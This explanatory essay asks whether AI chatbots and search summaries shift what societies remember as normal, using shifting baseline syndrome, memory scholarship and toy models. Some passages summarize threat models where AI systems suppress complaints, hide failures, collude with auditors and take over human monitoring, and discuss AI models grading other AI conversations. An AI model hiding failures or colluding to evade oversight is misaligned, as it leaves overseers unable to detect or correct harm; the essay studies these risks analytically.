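# How AI-Mediated Information May Change What Societies Remember as Normal

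## What reference points are and how AI comes between people and the record

A reference point, or baseline, is the past state against which people judge the present. Someone who thinks that rivers have become dirtier, or that politicians lie more now, is comparing today with an earlier time that they remember or have learned about from others. If their reference point changes, they can reach a different conclusion about the same present.

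AI systems now supply part of what people learn about the past and the present. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions about history and the news, and search engines place machine-written summaries above their links. AI mediation means that an AI system selects, summarizes or rewords information before a person sees it. Some writers fear that AI mediation is shifting societies' reference points slowly enough that few people will object. Others think the fear is exaggerated or misdirected. The idea behind the dispute comes from fisheries science and is older than chatbots.

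### Shifting baselines

In his 1995 essay "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish numbers and mix of species they found at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea, and to judge later catches against it. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that smaller stock as natural.

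A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 20% during each generation of scientists' working lives, a decline that is worrying but perhaps bearable. After five generations, the stock is at 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its original size, yet no scientist has seen it fall by more than 20%. In general, if each generation sees a fractional loss of *f*, the total loss after *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and only someone who knows the original size can see that total.

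Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency of each generation to treat the conditions it first knew as normal, so that long-term decline goes unnoticed. *Shifting baseline syndrome*, a 2018 review by the ecologists Soga and Gaston, covers the evidence for it, most of which comes from fisheries. In the upper Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen by at least 60% in 50 years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older fishers did. In a Yorkshire village, younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over 20 years.

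The strength of the effect is unsettled. A later systematic review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found the effect in many places, but its size varied widely. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation listed over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some studies elsewhere found almost no gap between generations. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found no significant difference between more and less experienced people's perceptions of the current, maximum or target numbers of various species. A further calculation suggested that any effect found in a larger sample would be too small to matter much in practice.

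Much of the supporting evidence also shares a weakness. It compares old and young people at a single moment, and an old fisher who recalls more fish may be remembering accurately or exaggerating. The systematic review lists such exaggeration, which it calls "memory illusion", among its possible biases. Only a record that does not depend on memory can show which is happening. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* reports a similar conclusion from the Yorkshire researchers, that time can warp individual and collective memories, so nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

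Soga and Gaston also consider missing information about the past to be arguably the fundamental cause of the syndrome, ahead of people's declining contact with nature and knowledge of it. People who lack older data rely on their own experience. Most environmental data series are recent. The majority of Europe's biodiversity monitoring schemes began late in the 20th century, when human pressure on nature was already more than half as strong as it is now, so even a diligent reader of the data starts from a damaged state.

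More data would not necessarily fix this. Soga and Gaston concede that very good evidence of long trends has sometimes failed to convince people, and they say the syndrome could speed up as data become more plentiful. Baselines can also shift upward. When a river gets cleaner, children who grow up beside it take clean water for granted and may underrate the improvement. Forgetting past conditions can therefore make a society too pessimistic as well as too complacent.

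When conditions decline, the syndrome reinforces itself. People who see a poor state as normal tolerate further loss, and officials who share their view set conservation targets too low, so the next generation is more likely to start from something worse. This kind of change is self-concealing because it alters the standards or records that people would have used to notice it.

### What carries a reference point, and what it takes to notice a change

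People know about a past state from personal memory, shared accounts and stored records. Personal memory is the most direct source, but it covers one lifetime at best. Shared accounts reach further back. They include grandparents' stories, school lessons, and whatever newspapers and films repeat until most people in a country know it by heart. Scholars use the term "collective memory" for what a group shares and considers significant about its past, which may differ from what historians establish. Stored records, such as catch ledgers, newspaper archives, statistical series and saved web pages, can outlast the people who made them. They do not change when opinion does, although people can lose them, alter them or leave them unread.

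These carriers can correct one another. A ledger can show where a fisher's memory is nostalgic, and the fisher can point out that the ledger omits the fish that crews threw back. This works only if the carriers are independent. AI mediation can undermine that independence because people may reach both the shared accounts and the stored records through a single system.

Detecting a slow change requires a past value, a present value measured in a comparable way, and someone to compare the two. A record of the past is not enough if no one uses it. Historical records from the Dogger Bank, a sandbank in the North Sea, show human activity since before the 16th century and prolonged declines in fish abundance. Planners nevertheless set conservation targets for protected areas there using only present-day data, according to research that Soga and Gaston cite.

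The comparable measure is easy to overlook. Write *x* for the true state of a thing and *e* for the error of the tool that measures it. The change that someone reads off between time 0 and time 1 is then

(*x*₁ + *e*₁) − (*x*₀ + *e*₀) = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) + (*e*₁ − *e*₀),

that is, the true change plus the change in the tool's error. A constant error drops out: bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy still show correctly how much weight someone has gained. Scales whose error creeps from two kilos to five will show a gain of three kilos in someone whose weight has not moved, or hide a loss of three. This is instrument drift, a change in the measuring tool that looks like a change in the thing measured. It matters for AI whenever people use a model to assess both past and present and the company replaces the model in between.

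### How an AI system makes an answer

If someone asks a chatbot whether fishing on the Dogger Bank was better a century ago, the reply can draw on the text a company trained the model on, pages a search tool fetches at that moment, and instructions the company wrote in advance.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The finished model holds statistical patterns from that text, mostly without any label for the page or year they came from.

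Selection starts before training. The training data contains only material that somebody has digitized, that the developers could obtain and that their filters let through, and it stops at some date. A claim that appears on ten thousand pages will usually influence the model more than one that survives in a single harbour ledger. If most of the available writing about the Dogger Bank dates from the past thirty years, the model has little earlier material to learn from. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of which answers are better. This later training favours certain tones, lengths and ways of handling disagreement, so it shapes much of the wording that users see.

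Many assistants also search the web. Software turns the question into one or more queries, a search index ranks the matching pages, and the system copies passages from a few of them into the text that the model receives. A page can be left out because its publisher blocks AI companies' crawlers, its link no longer works, or it ranks too low. Sometimes the system uses a page but doesn't copy the relevant paragraph. The wording of the query also affects which pages are found. A search for "Dogger Bank fish stocks" will turn up different pages from a search for "Dogger Bank trawling history".

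The company's instructions, known as the system prompt, are placed before the user's question, and users usually do not see them. These instructions can set the tone and length of answers, rank some kinds of source above others and set rules for treating contested subjects. Companies also decide when an AI answer appears at all. Google switches off AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute.

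With all this in place, the model produces the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes

*p*(*wₜ* | *I*, *Q*, *R*, *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁),

the probability of the next token *wₜ* given the instructions *I*, the question *Q*, the retrieved passages *R* and the part of the answer that already exists. The software picks a token, adds it to the answer and repeats. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a source's dates, quantities or doubts will survive. Say that a retrieved page puts the fall in catches at "perhaps half between 1910 and 1950". The answer might state that stocks declined during the 20th century. That would be accurate, and of little use as a reference point, because the past value has disappeared in the rewording. Plain mistakes occur too: journalists from 22 public broadcasters found a significant fault in almost half of the answers they graded for the EBU's *News Integrity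 in AI Assistants* (2025), a study with the European Broadcasting Union.

Editors, librarians and textbook writers have always selected, omitted and reworded material, but their work leaves fixed editions that a critic can compare with newer ones thirty years later. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, and unless someone saves the conversation, there may be no public copy to check later.

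### How many people use these systems

By late September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025 and has given no total since.

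Company user counts are probably too high, but the audience is very large even if the true numbers are much lower. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. It estimated about 1.1 billion a month for ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in its research that it can count people with several accounts or devices more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* raised the same objection to the 1.2 billion figure.

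Search also brings AI answers to people who never decided to consult a chatbot. Google's AI Mode, which answers queries in conversational form, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described AI Mode and AI Overviews as a single search experience.

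News is a much smaller part of this use. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Ten per cent of them use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The United Kingdom has the lowest rate of any country surveyed, at 4%. In South Korea the rate doubled within a year to 14%, but it did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany.

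Most of the people behind these percentages are heavy consumers of news who also read and watch a great deal elsewhere, so they are better placed than most to notice a bad answer. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, although self-reported habits are unreliable. About a third use chatbots to judge whether a news source can be trusted. For them, the system comes between the reader and the record and also influences which records the reader believes.

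The survey's figures cover only standalone chatbots, so they miss people who read AI summaries on search pages. They also concern news, and none of them measures how often people ask AI systems about the past, which would bear more directly on reference points.

### Where opinions divide

Writers fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that AI mediation shifts what people regard as normal and weakens the records that would expose the shift. The second, made up of memory scholars, asks how remembering changes when people do it together with machines. The third is more optimistic and argues that societies have many ways of noticing change and keep using them. The fourth focuses on how people use and govern the technology. Some in this camp expect AI to make old records easier to find and read, and some think that whoever controls the systems matters more than the systems do.

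Much of their disagreement can be tested against evidence. One question is whether errors in AI answers are random or directional. Random errors should largely cancel out over many answers, but directional errors, which lean the same way each time, could shift a whole society's reference point. It also matters whether people remember and believe different things after reading AI answers, and whether personalization gives each person a different account of the past. Other disagreements are about how much of the record survives online and how far governments and owners can steer what models produce about it. The remaining questions are about measurement, including whether language models can track social change without drifting themselves, and whether official statistics remain a check unaffected by AI mediation.

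## The argument that AI shifts the sense of normal and hides the shift

Writers who fear that AI mediation moves a society's reference point are worried about concealment as well as error. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. People increasingly learn about the past through AI systems.
2. The accounts these systems give lean in one direction: they make the past look more like the present than it was.
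3. People's sense of what is normal follows the accounts they read.
4. When people check whether things have got worse, they use the same systems, or tools built on them.
5. Society therefore under-reports decline, and the people doing the checking do not notice the shortfall.

The first four steps are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. The last step follows from them by arithmetic if few people consult an independent record. Usage figures support only part of the first step, since they do not count questions about the past. The direction of the lean also matters, because accounts that made the past look better than it was would have the opposite effect, and people would see decline where there was little.

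No writer discussed here defends all five steps. Each supplies a part, and they differ about the mechanism.

### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a society could go badly wrong without agreeing that it had. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The essay starts from the gap between what people care about and what they can easily measure. A police force can reduce reported crimes, for example, without preventing crime. Machine learning widens that gap because it finds strategies by trial and error against a measurable score. In Christiano's scenario, the police eventually receive fewer complaints because automated systems suppress them and hide failures. Legislation seems to work because the same methods have made people less able to see the problems it was meant to solve.

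Christiano concludes that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have failed. In his scenario, people do get richer for a while, and intellectual elites are unsure whether the situation is good or bad. Much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong, but its demands for reform are badly aimed. So the public's sense of normal never fully adapts, and people stay uneasy but cannot agree on what is wrong. Christiano barely discusses memory, and his essay bears more on how people check for decline than on what they remember.

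*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published in 2021, describes how human checks on AI could fail. At first people catch problems, such as an AI financial adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and an automated factory that colludes with its auditors. They respond sensibly by penalizing systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites. But machines gradually take over the monitoring too. Eventually people can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system, and years of training have shaped that system's judgments so that nothing ever causes trouble. Watchdog systems don't help, because a model trained to find alarming stories can always produce one, and people stop listening. The story is informal, and in it alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse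 than Christiano expects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to culture, in which it includes beliefs, values, practices and media. In its evolutionary account, ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all depended on human hosts. Useful practices, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them, while ruinous ones tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. This feedback limited how harmful a culture could become, though it never guaranteed a good one. It weakens if AI systems create, select and pass on a growing share of culture and later models train on the results, because ideas can then spread without doing people any good.

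Kulveit and colleagues note in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Many past societies, for example, would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If so, people's contentment with their culture is weak evidence that it serves them, because the culture helped to set the standard by which they judge it. Kulveit and colleagues think researchers can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, but concede that, for many of the systems they want to measure, "we lack external reference points".

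They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that cultures could drift into catastrophic harm because the pressures that once favoured beneficial customs have weakened. His argument does not depend on AI, so evidence of harmful cultural drift would not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

Sahoo (2026) centres the argument of *Memetic Capture* on concealment. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but Sahoo calls cultural displacement "self-concealing" because people experience it as a change in what they want. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents progressively displace people in producing, choosing and passing on culture, and people can no longer recognize that it is happening. A displacement that people did recognize would fall outside this definition, which leaves the claim open to the objection that nobody could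 test it.

Sahoo nevertheless proposes a way to measure the process, a Cultural Human Influence Index:

*C* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*.

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. *P* is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made culture. *S* is the share of distribution and recommendation decisions that people make or meaningfully oversee. *R* is the share of social interaction time that people spend with one another rather than with AI. *D* is the diversity of AI-generated culture divided by the diversity of human culture in the same jurisdiction, capped at 1. Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights.

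Researchers could estimate *P*, *S* and *R* from present-day data alone, but *D* compares AI output with human culture, which can itself change. Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, which is higher when works are spread evenly over many categories, such as languages and artistic traditions. Sixteen equally common categories give an entropy of 4 bits, and four give 2 bits. If AI output has an entropy of 2 bits and human culture has 4, *D* is 0.5. If human culture then narrows to 2 bits under AI's influence, *D* rises to a perfect 1, although AI output has become no more varied. Sahoo acknowledges the problem and would have the assemblies recalibrate the standard, but their members would be living in the narrowed culture and would need a dated record of earlier human culture to do so.

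The proposal's annual trigger could also miss a slow decline. Regulators would have to open a review whenever a term fell by more than a set amount within 12 months. If that amount were 5 percentage points, a term could fall by 4 points a year for a decade, from 90% to 50%, without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning thresholds, which would catch such a decline as long as nobody lowered them.

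Writing on environmental memory has brought the argument back to shifting baseline syndrome. The syndrome depends on missing information about the past, and image generators can fill that gap with convincing inventions. Fake pictures of a Greenland glacier that never shrank could suggest that nothing has changed, while fake pictures of a devastated past could make present damage look like recovery. This extension is openly speculative about what such images might do if enough of them circulated, and it does not rest on measured changes in people's beliefs about glaciers.

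### A toy model of the delayed alarm

A simple model shows what the argument requires. Suppose an indicator of something good, such as the size of a fish stock, starts at 100 and falls by 1 point a year. People raise the alarm when they perceive a fall of 15 points. If they have an accurate record of the starting value, they do so in year 15, when the indicator is at 85.

Now suppose they know the present value but learn the starting value from accounts that place it too close to the present one. Let *s* be the share of the true gap between the two values that these accounts preserve. After *t* years the indicator has fallen *t* points, but they perceive a fall of *s* × *t*, so the alarm comes in year 15/*s*. If the accounts halve the gap, *s* = 0.5 and the alarm comes in year 30, with the indicator at 70.

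Retelling lengthens the delay. Suppose a chatbot summarizes an article that summarizes a report, and each retelling preserves 80% of the gap. After *k* retellings, 0.8ᵏ of the gap remains. Five retellings leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the alarm doesn't sound until year 46, when the indicator has fallen to 54.

In each of these cases the alarm comes late, but it does come. For it never to come, people must also stop going back to the original. Imagine that each year's account relies only on the previous year's. Every year the indicator falls by another point, and the new account keeps 80% of the gap that has built up. If *g* is the perceived fall, then

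*gₜ* = 0.8 × (*gₜ*₋₁ + 1).

Starting from zero, *g* climbs to 0.8, then 1.44, then 1.95, and levels off at 4, because 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4. People never perceive a fall of more than 4 points, even when the indicator reaches zero. This is a pure case of self-concealing change, but it depends on how much of the gap each year's account keeps. If that share were 95% instead of 80%, the perceived fall would level off at 19 points, and the alarm would come in year 31.

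Random error does not produce this kind of delay. Suppose each person's account misstates the starting value by about 10 points, too high as often as too low. Some people will raise the alarm far too early. If the errors are normally distributed, about 16% of people will already perceive a fall of at least 15 points in year 5. Others will be late, but the average perception will be right. Averaging 100 independent accounts also reduces the typical error to 10/√100, or 1 point. It does not reduce an error that all the accounts share. If every account places the starting value halfway between its true value and the present one, the average will too.

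Random errors cancel only if they are independent. If one model gives millions of people the same chance mistake about herring, that mistake works like a directional error for herring. Such mistakes may still cancel across subjects, if the model overstates the decline of some species and understates that of others. A directional error can also exaggerate the gap. If accounts overstated it by half, people would raise the alarm in year 10.

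One unaltered record can cancel the effect if enough people consult it. If a fifth of the population looks up the true starting value while everyone else relies on the halfway accounts, the average perceived fall is 0.2*t* + 0.8 × 0.5*t* = 0.6*t*, which reaches 15 in year 25 instead of year 30. If half look it up, the alarm comes in year 20.

Averages probably understate what a record can do, because alarms spread. If a single statistical office or newspaper can alert everyone, a few careful readers are enough to bring the alarm back to year 15. If they have to persuade a majority first, more of them are needed. A record also helps only if people use it and believe it. The planners who set targets for the Dogger Bank used present-day data instead. Belief may become harder to secure once anyone can dismiss a genuine photograph of a dead reef as AI-generated.

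### How realistic the assumptions are

Language models may lean toward the present when they describe the past. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, described the risk that models trained on today's text will carry modern knowledge, assumptions and norms into historical settings. Fine-tuning (further training on selected material) seemed unlikely to remove the risk by itself. *Chronologic* (2026) tests for this problem by asking a model to answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have. The test was designed with casual users as well as historians in mind, since someone who asks what Victorians thought about a social problem may have no way of spotting a modern answer.

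*Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) used language models to extract information about climate from centuries-old writing. When the models had no worked examples, their errors ran steadily warmer as the texts became more recent, and this pattern recurred in six independently developed model families. The researchers attribute this to the models inferring roughly when a text was written and their built-in expectations then overriding its content. They admit that the error pattern cannot show whether those expectations were reasonable for the period or simply modern.

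Even a clear bias like this one can either hide a trend or exaggerate it, depending on what people compare. Using the models to compare an early text with a later one would overstate the warming, because the error is larger for the later text. Comparing the models' overly warm reading of the past with a modern thermometer reading would understate it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people's revisions of a text changed its meaning in small and varied ways, while language models' revisions changed it a lot, and mostly in the same direction. The models' versions were unlike any of the essays people had written. This is good evidence that model errors need not cancel out, but it does not show that they make accounts of the past more like the present.

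In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in retelling that fits the toy model's mathematics. They gave a model a text, passed its output to another copy of the model, and continued for 50 rounds, tracking how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text became. Their fitted equations describe a pull toward a fixed point, where the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor from one chain to the next. The pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they were free to continue it.

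The fixed point in these experiments came from the models' own tendencies, such as a strong preference for inoffensive language, not from the state of the world. The toy model would apply only if a language model's usual account of a subject were close to present conditions. That could happen where recent writing dominates the training data, but Perez and colleagues did not test it, and the models they used are now old. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, also found that longer chains distorted a text more. Tighter instructions and less randomness in word choice reduced the distortion.

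The assumption that each retelling keeps only 80% looks harsh for newer models. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents and then undo each edit. A perfect model would have returned the original. After 20 steps, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. If the damage built up evenly, each step kept about 98.6%, and losing the 20% that the toy model loses in one retelling would take about 15 steps. The comparison is rough because an editing score doesn't measure a gap between past and present.

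Most of the damage also came from a few severe errors, which fits poorly with the slow erosion that the argument describes. A decade of catches suddenly missing from a ledger is easier to notice than a small change in every figure. Laban and colleagues caution, though, that people who delegate work may lack the time or expertise to check it.

Researchers already use AI systems to look for harm that AI systems may be causing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models from the AI company Anthropic to grade 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Among other things, the models assessed the risk that a conversation would leave the user with distorted beliefs, and they rated that risk as severe in 0.076% of conversations.

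The argument warns about this arrangement, yet it did not automatically produce reassuring results. When the researchers applied the same kind of grading to older conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, partly because the mix of users who give feedback may have changed.

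Sharma and colleagues also compared the main grading model's ratings with human ones. More than 95% fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. This standard is loose because a model that rated every severe case as moderate would still meet it, so the comparison could miss a modest bias toward leniency. But the human ratings came from outside the system, so the comparison would have revealed a bias strong enough to make the model rate severe cases as harmless.

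## How memory scholars see AI's part in collective memory

Memory scholars, who study how families, nations and religions remember, mostly reject the idea that people once had fairly direct access to the past, which fears about AI shifting reference points tend to assume. Groups have always remembered through conversation, ritual, buildings, books and broadcasts, and each medium has favoured some parts of the past over others. On this view, AI is the latest such medium, and the useful question is what it does that earlier ones did not.

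### Group memory before AI

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who introduced the term "collective memory", argued in the 1920s that even private memories depend on other people. By the "social frames" of memory, he meant first of all the people around us, who help us recall what we did together, as Erll (2011) explains in *The Invention of Cultural Memory*. He also meant the dates, concepts and habits of thought we learn from them. On this account, Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would still have remembered things the way a middle-class Englishman would.

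Halbwachs also thought that groups rebuild their past to suit present needs, keeping what fits their self-image and stressing how little they have changed. If he was right, collective memory is an unreliable reference point, because a group that prizes continuity will tend to overlook its own decline, with or without AI. The historian Marc Bloch objected that Halbwachs had turned the psychology of individuals into a property of groups. Halbwachs worked on a fuller statement of his theory for more than 15 years and left it unfinished when he died at Buchenwald in 1945. In that book, published in English as *The Collective Memory* (1980), he wrote that once no group still carries a memory, people can preserve it only by writing it down.

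Jan and Aleida Assmann, two German scholars of culture, divide collective memory into two kinds. Communicative memory is passed on in everyday talk and needs no specialists. According to Jan Assmann's *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* (1995), it reaches back 80 years, or 100 at most, from the present, so the period it covers moves forward with time. Cultural memory consists of what a society has fixed in texts, rites, images and monuments. It can last for millennia, but it depends on specialists such as priests, teachers and archivists to maintain it.

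There is a gap between communicative and cultural memory. Assmann (2008), in *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, cites the anthropologist Jan Vansina, who found that African oral societies knew a lot about recent generations and about the origin of the world, but little about the time in between. Vansina called this the "floating gap" because it moves forward with each generation. Shifting baseline syndrome looks much the same. The condition of a river 120 years ago is too distant to be passed on in conversation, so it is remembered only if somebody gave it a lasting form.

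Even that may not be enough, as the neglected Dogger Bank records show. Assmann separates what an archive holds from what people in the present use.

Some statistical evidence suggests that media shape what societies remember. In *Human Collective Memory from Biographical Data*, Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2016) found that the introduction of printing coincided with a sharp change in the number of people per capita whose biographies still circulate. The arrival of printing, film, radio and television also coincided with shifts in those people's occupations. These correlations are weak evidence of cause, since much else changed in the same periods.

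Distrust of new media is also old. Indian Brahmins and Celtic Druids avoided writing down sacred knowledge, usually on the grounds that copyists would introduce errors. Assmann thinks they actually feared that writing would reveal secrets to the uninitiated. People who complain about accuracy can therefore be hiding a worry about control, so it makes sense to distinguish the two concerns in complaints about AI.

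### How quickly attention fades

Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists*, put the Assmanns' distinction into mathematical form, using a model that Candia had published with other colleagues in 2019. Let *u* be the attention that a work receives because people are talking about it, and *v* the attention it receives because people consult records. Then

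d*u*/d*t* = −(*p* + *r*)*u* and d*v*/d*t* = *ru* − *qv*.

Attention from talk dies away at rate *p* and passes into records at rate *r*, while attention to records fades at rate *q*. If a new work starts with an amount *N* of attention, all of it from talk, the total after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *N*/(*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*) exp(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r* exp(−*qt*)].

The first term in the square brackets shrinks fast and the second slowly, so the curve has two phases. With the made-up values *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.02, attention falls to 25% of its starting level in five years. It then takes another 25 years to fall to 11%.

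The 2019 study tested this curve on citations of physics papers and American patents, and on online attention to songs, films and famous athletes. Citations attract more citations, so to isolate the effect of age, the researchers compared papers and patents that already had the same number. The two-phase curve generally fitted better than the simpler curves in earlier work. The researchers estimated that the phase in which talk dominates lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for athletes' biographies.

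These data measure attention, which is only a rough stand-in for memory. People can remember a song without playing it. For songs, films and athletes, the researchers also compared old and new items at a single moment, a weakness shared by surveys that compare old fishers with young ones. The researchers inferred from the shape of the curve that the fast phase is talk, and nothing else in the data identifies it as such.

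Later work suggests that the two-phase curve is less universal than the 2019 study claimed. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) found that it was the best fit for the American album chart, with recorded memory overtaking talk after about 68 weeks, but that a different curve fitted the singles chart better. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 people for 400 days after their deaths and needed another formula. The initial burst of talk fell below the steady background level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that the 2019 curve suits only slow, year-by-year change. Across these studies, attention usually drops fast and then slowly.

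Candia and Uzzi found that forgetting sped up among both inventors and physicists as the amount of information grew, although both groups also seemed to become choosier about what they kept. If the volume of information is the cause, a large increase in machine-written text could speed up forgetting further. This remains a guess, because their data end well before chatbots.

### A past that people can talk to

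Chatbots fit badly into the Assmanns' scheme because they deliver the contents of cultural memory in the manner of communicative memory. Using one feels like everyday conversation, but people in conversation swap roles and tell one another what they have lived through. A chatbot has no lived experience to recount, and it can discuss 1880 as readily as last week.

Andrew Hoskins, who works on AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls this mixture of human and machine a "third way of memory" in *AI and memory* (2024). He argues in part that the past has become conversational. Japan's national broadcaster, for example, recorded a survivor of the Hiroshima bomb, Yoshiko Kajimoto, answering 900 questions. Visitors choose from 99 questions and hear her recorded answer from a life-size image of her. A generative version could compose answers she never gave, and Hoskins wants Japanese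 law to protect survivors' testimony from such use.

Hoskins argues more broadly that AI produces a past that nobody ever experienced. People ordinarily forget because they never took something in or cannot retrieve it, whereas a generative system assembles scattered traces into an account or picture that was never in anyone's memory. He finds hope in this as well as danger. A design studio in Barcelona worked with Carmen, a 94-year-old woman whose mother used to pay a family to let them stand on a balcony from which they could see Carmen's father in a political prison. No photograph of the scene existed, so the studio generated several images. Carmen recognized the scene only in a blurred, distorted one.

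Carmen's recognition of the image is not evidence that it is accurate, and there is no original to compare it with. If such images circulated as records, later viewers could not tell which details people had remembered and which the software had added.

In 2021 the psychologist Daniel Schacter told Hoskins that there was no evidence that using digital media had changed people's memory in general, though he thought it might eventually. Hoskins replies that generative AI is a step change. He may be right, since the interview took place before ChatGPT, but he supports the claim with examples rather than measurements.

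### The worry about a standard version

Other scholars fear that AI will replace differing memories of an event with a single account. In *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Taha Yasseri argues that language models tend to repeat the dominant account because they favour the most probable continuation of a text. Developers then train later models on text that includes those repetitions. Readers who see the same account everywhere may mistake it for a consensus among independent sources, and people who remember the event differently may stop saying so.

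AI models could strengthen the majority account of an event when they are trained on earlier models' output. Suppose 70% of the writing about a strike blames the employers and 30% blames the union. A model that always gives the likelier version will blame the employers every time. If its output makes up half of the next model's training text, and the original writing makes up the rest, the share blaming the employers rises to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%. Mixing that text equally with the next model's output raises the share to 92.5%.

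The example is exaggerated. Software normally picks tokens with some randomness, developers filter their training data, and a good answer might be that people disagree about who was to blame. Yasseri contrasts chatbots with Wikipedia, where rival accounts can appear side by side and readers can inspect the editing. Much of his criticism would not apply to a chatbot that presented both versions with their sources.

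In *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, Shur-Ofry (2025) shares the worry, partly because models she tested named a narrower range of historical figures than people did. She adds that summaries keep readers away from diaries, photographs, letters and witness statements. That matters most for extreme events such as the Holocaust, which people in ordinary circumstances struggle to grasp as real. A smooth, fully accurate summary can still fail to convey how different the past was. Her remedies include a market with several competing models and copyright exceptions that let museums and archives digitize whole collections.

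### Will the past dominate or disappear?

In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) argues that his colleagues misdescribe the technology when they write about humans and machines sharing the work of memory. He argues that a model is made of traces that people left behind, as a pancake is made of eggs, milk and flour. When it edits an essay or identifies a tumour, the recorded activity of earlier people affects the present. He concludes that every use of such a system is an act of memory, and that the balance of power at stake is between past and present generations.

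Öhman's example is the law. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to authors who take turns writing a novel. Each must respect the earlier chapters but also decide how the story should continue. Judges who rely on AI trained on old rulings would hand that decision to the AI. The statutes, the precedents and their interpretation would then all come from the past. Öhman calls this a "tyranny of the past", and he would object to it even if the AI were unbiased and more accurate than any judge.

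The thesis has limits, some of which Öhman states. It leaves out systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human data, and it leaves open whether machine-written training text counts as a trace of the past. Developers also make choices in the present when they rate answers, write instructions and connect models to search tools. Old text contains many arguments for reform, so a model can help a judge overturn a precedent as well as follow one. Researchers could measure whether judges who use AI depart from precedent less often, but Öhman does not try to.

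Öhman's fear seems to be the reverse of the shifting-baseline argument. He expects the past to influence the present too much, while writers who worry about reference points expect people to forget it. The difference would show in a country where people worked 60 hours a week in 1880 and 40 in 1980, and which moves to 32 hours in 2030. If Öhman is right, chatbots that draft contracts and advise managers will keep treating 40 hours as full-time work because so much old text assumes it, and the old norm will persist. If the shifting-baseline argument is right, people will forget the 60-hour week, see 40 hours, and later 32, as natural, and underrate how much has improved.

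AI could lead societies to forget the past and still keep them under its influence. A model's idea of a normal week is likely to come from whichever period produced most of its text, which is too recent for someone asking about 1880 and too old for someone asking about 2030. Forgetting can even strengthen the past's influence, because people who do not know that earlier generations fought to shorten the working week may assume its current length is natural.

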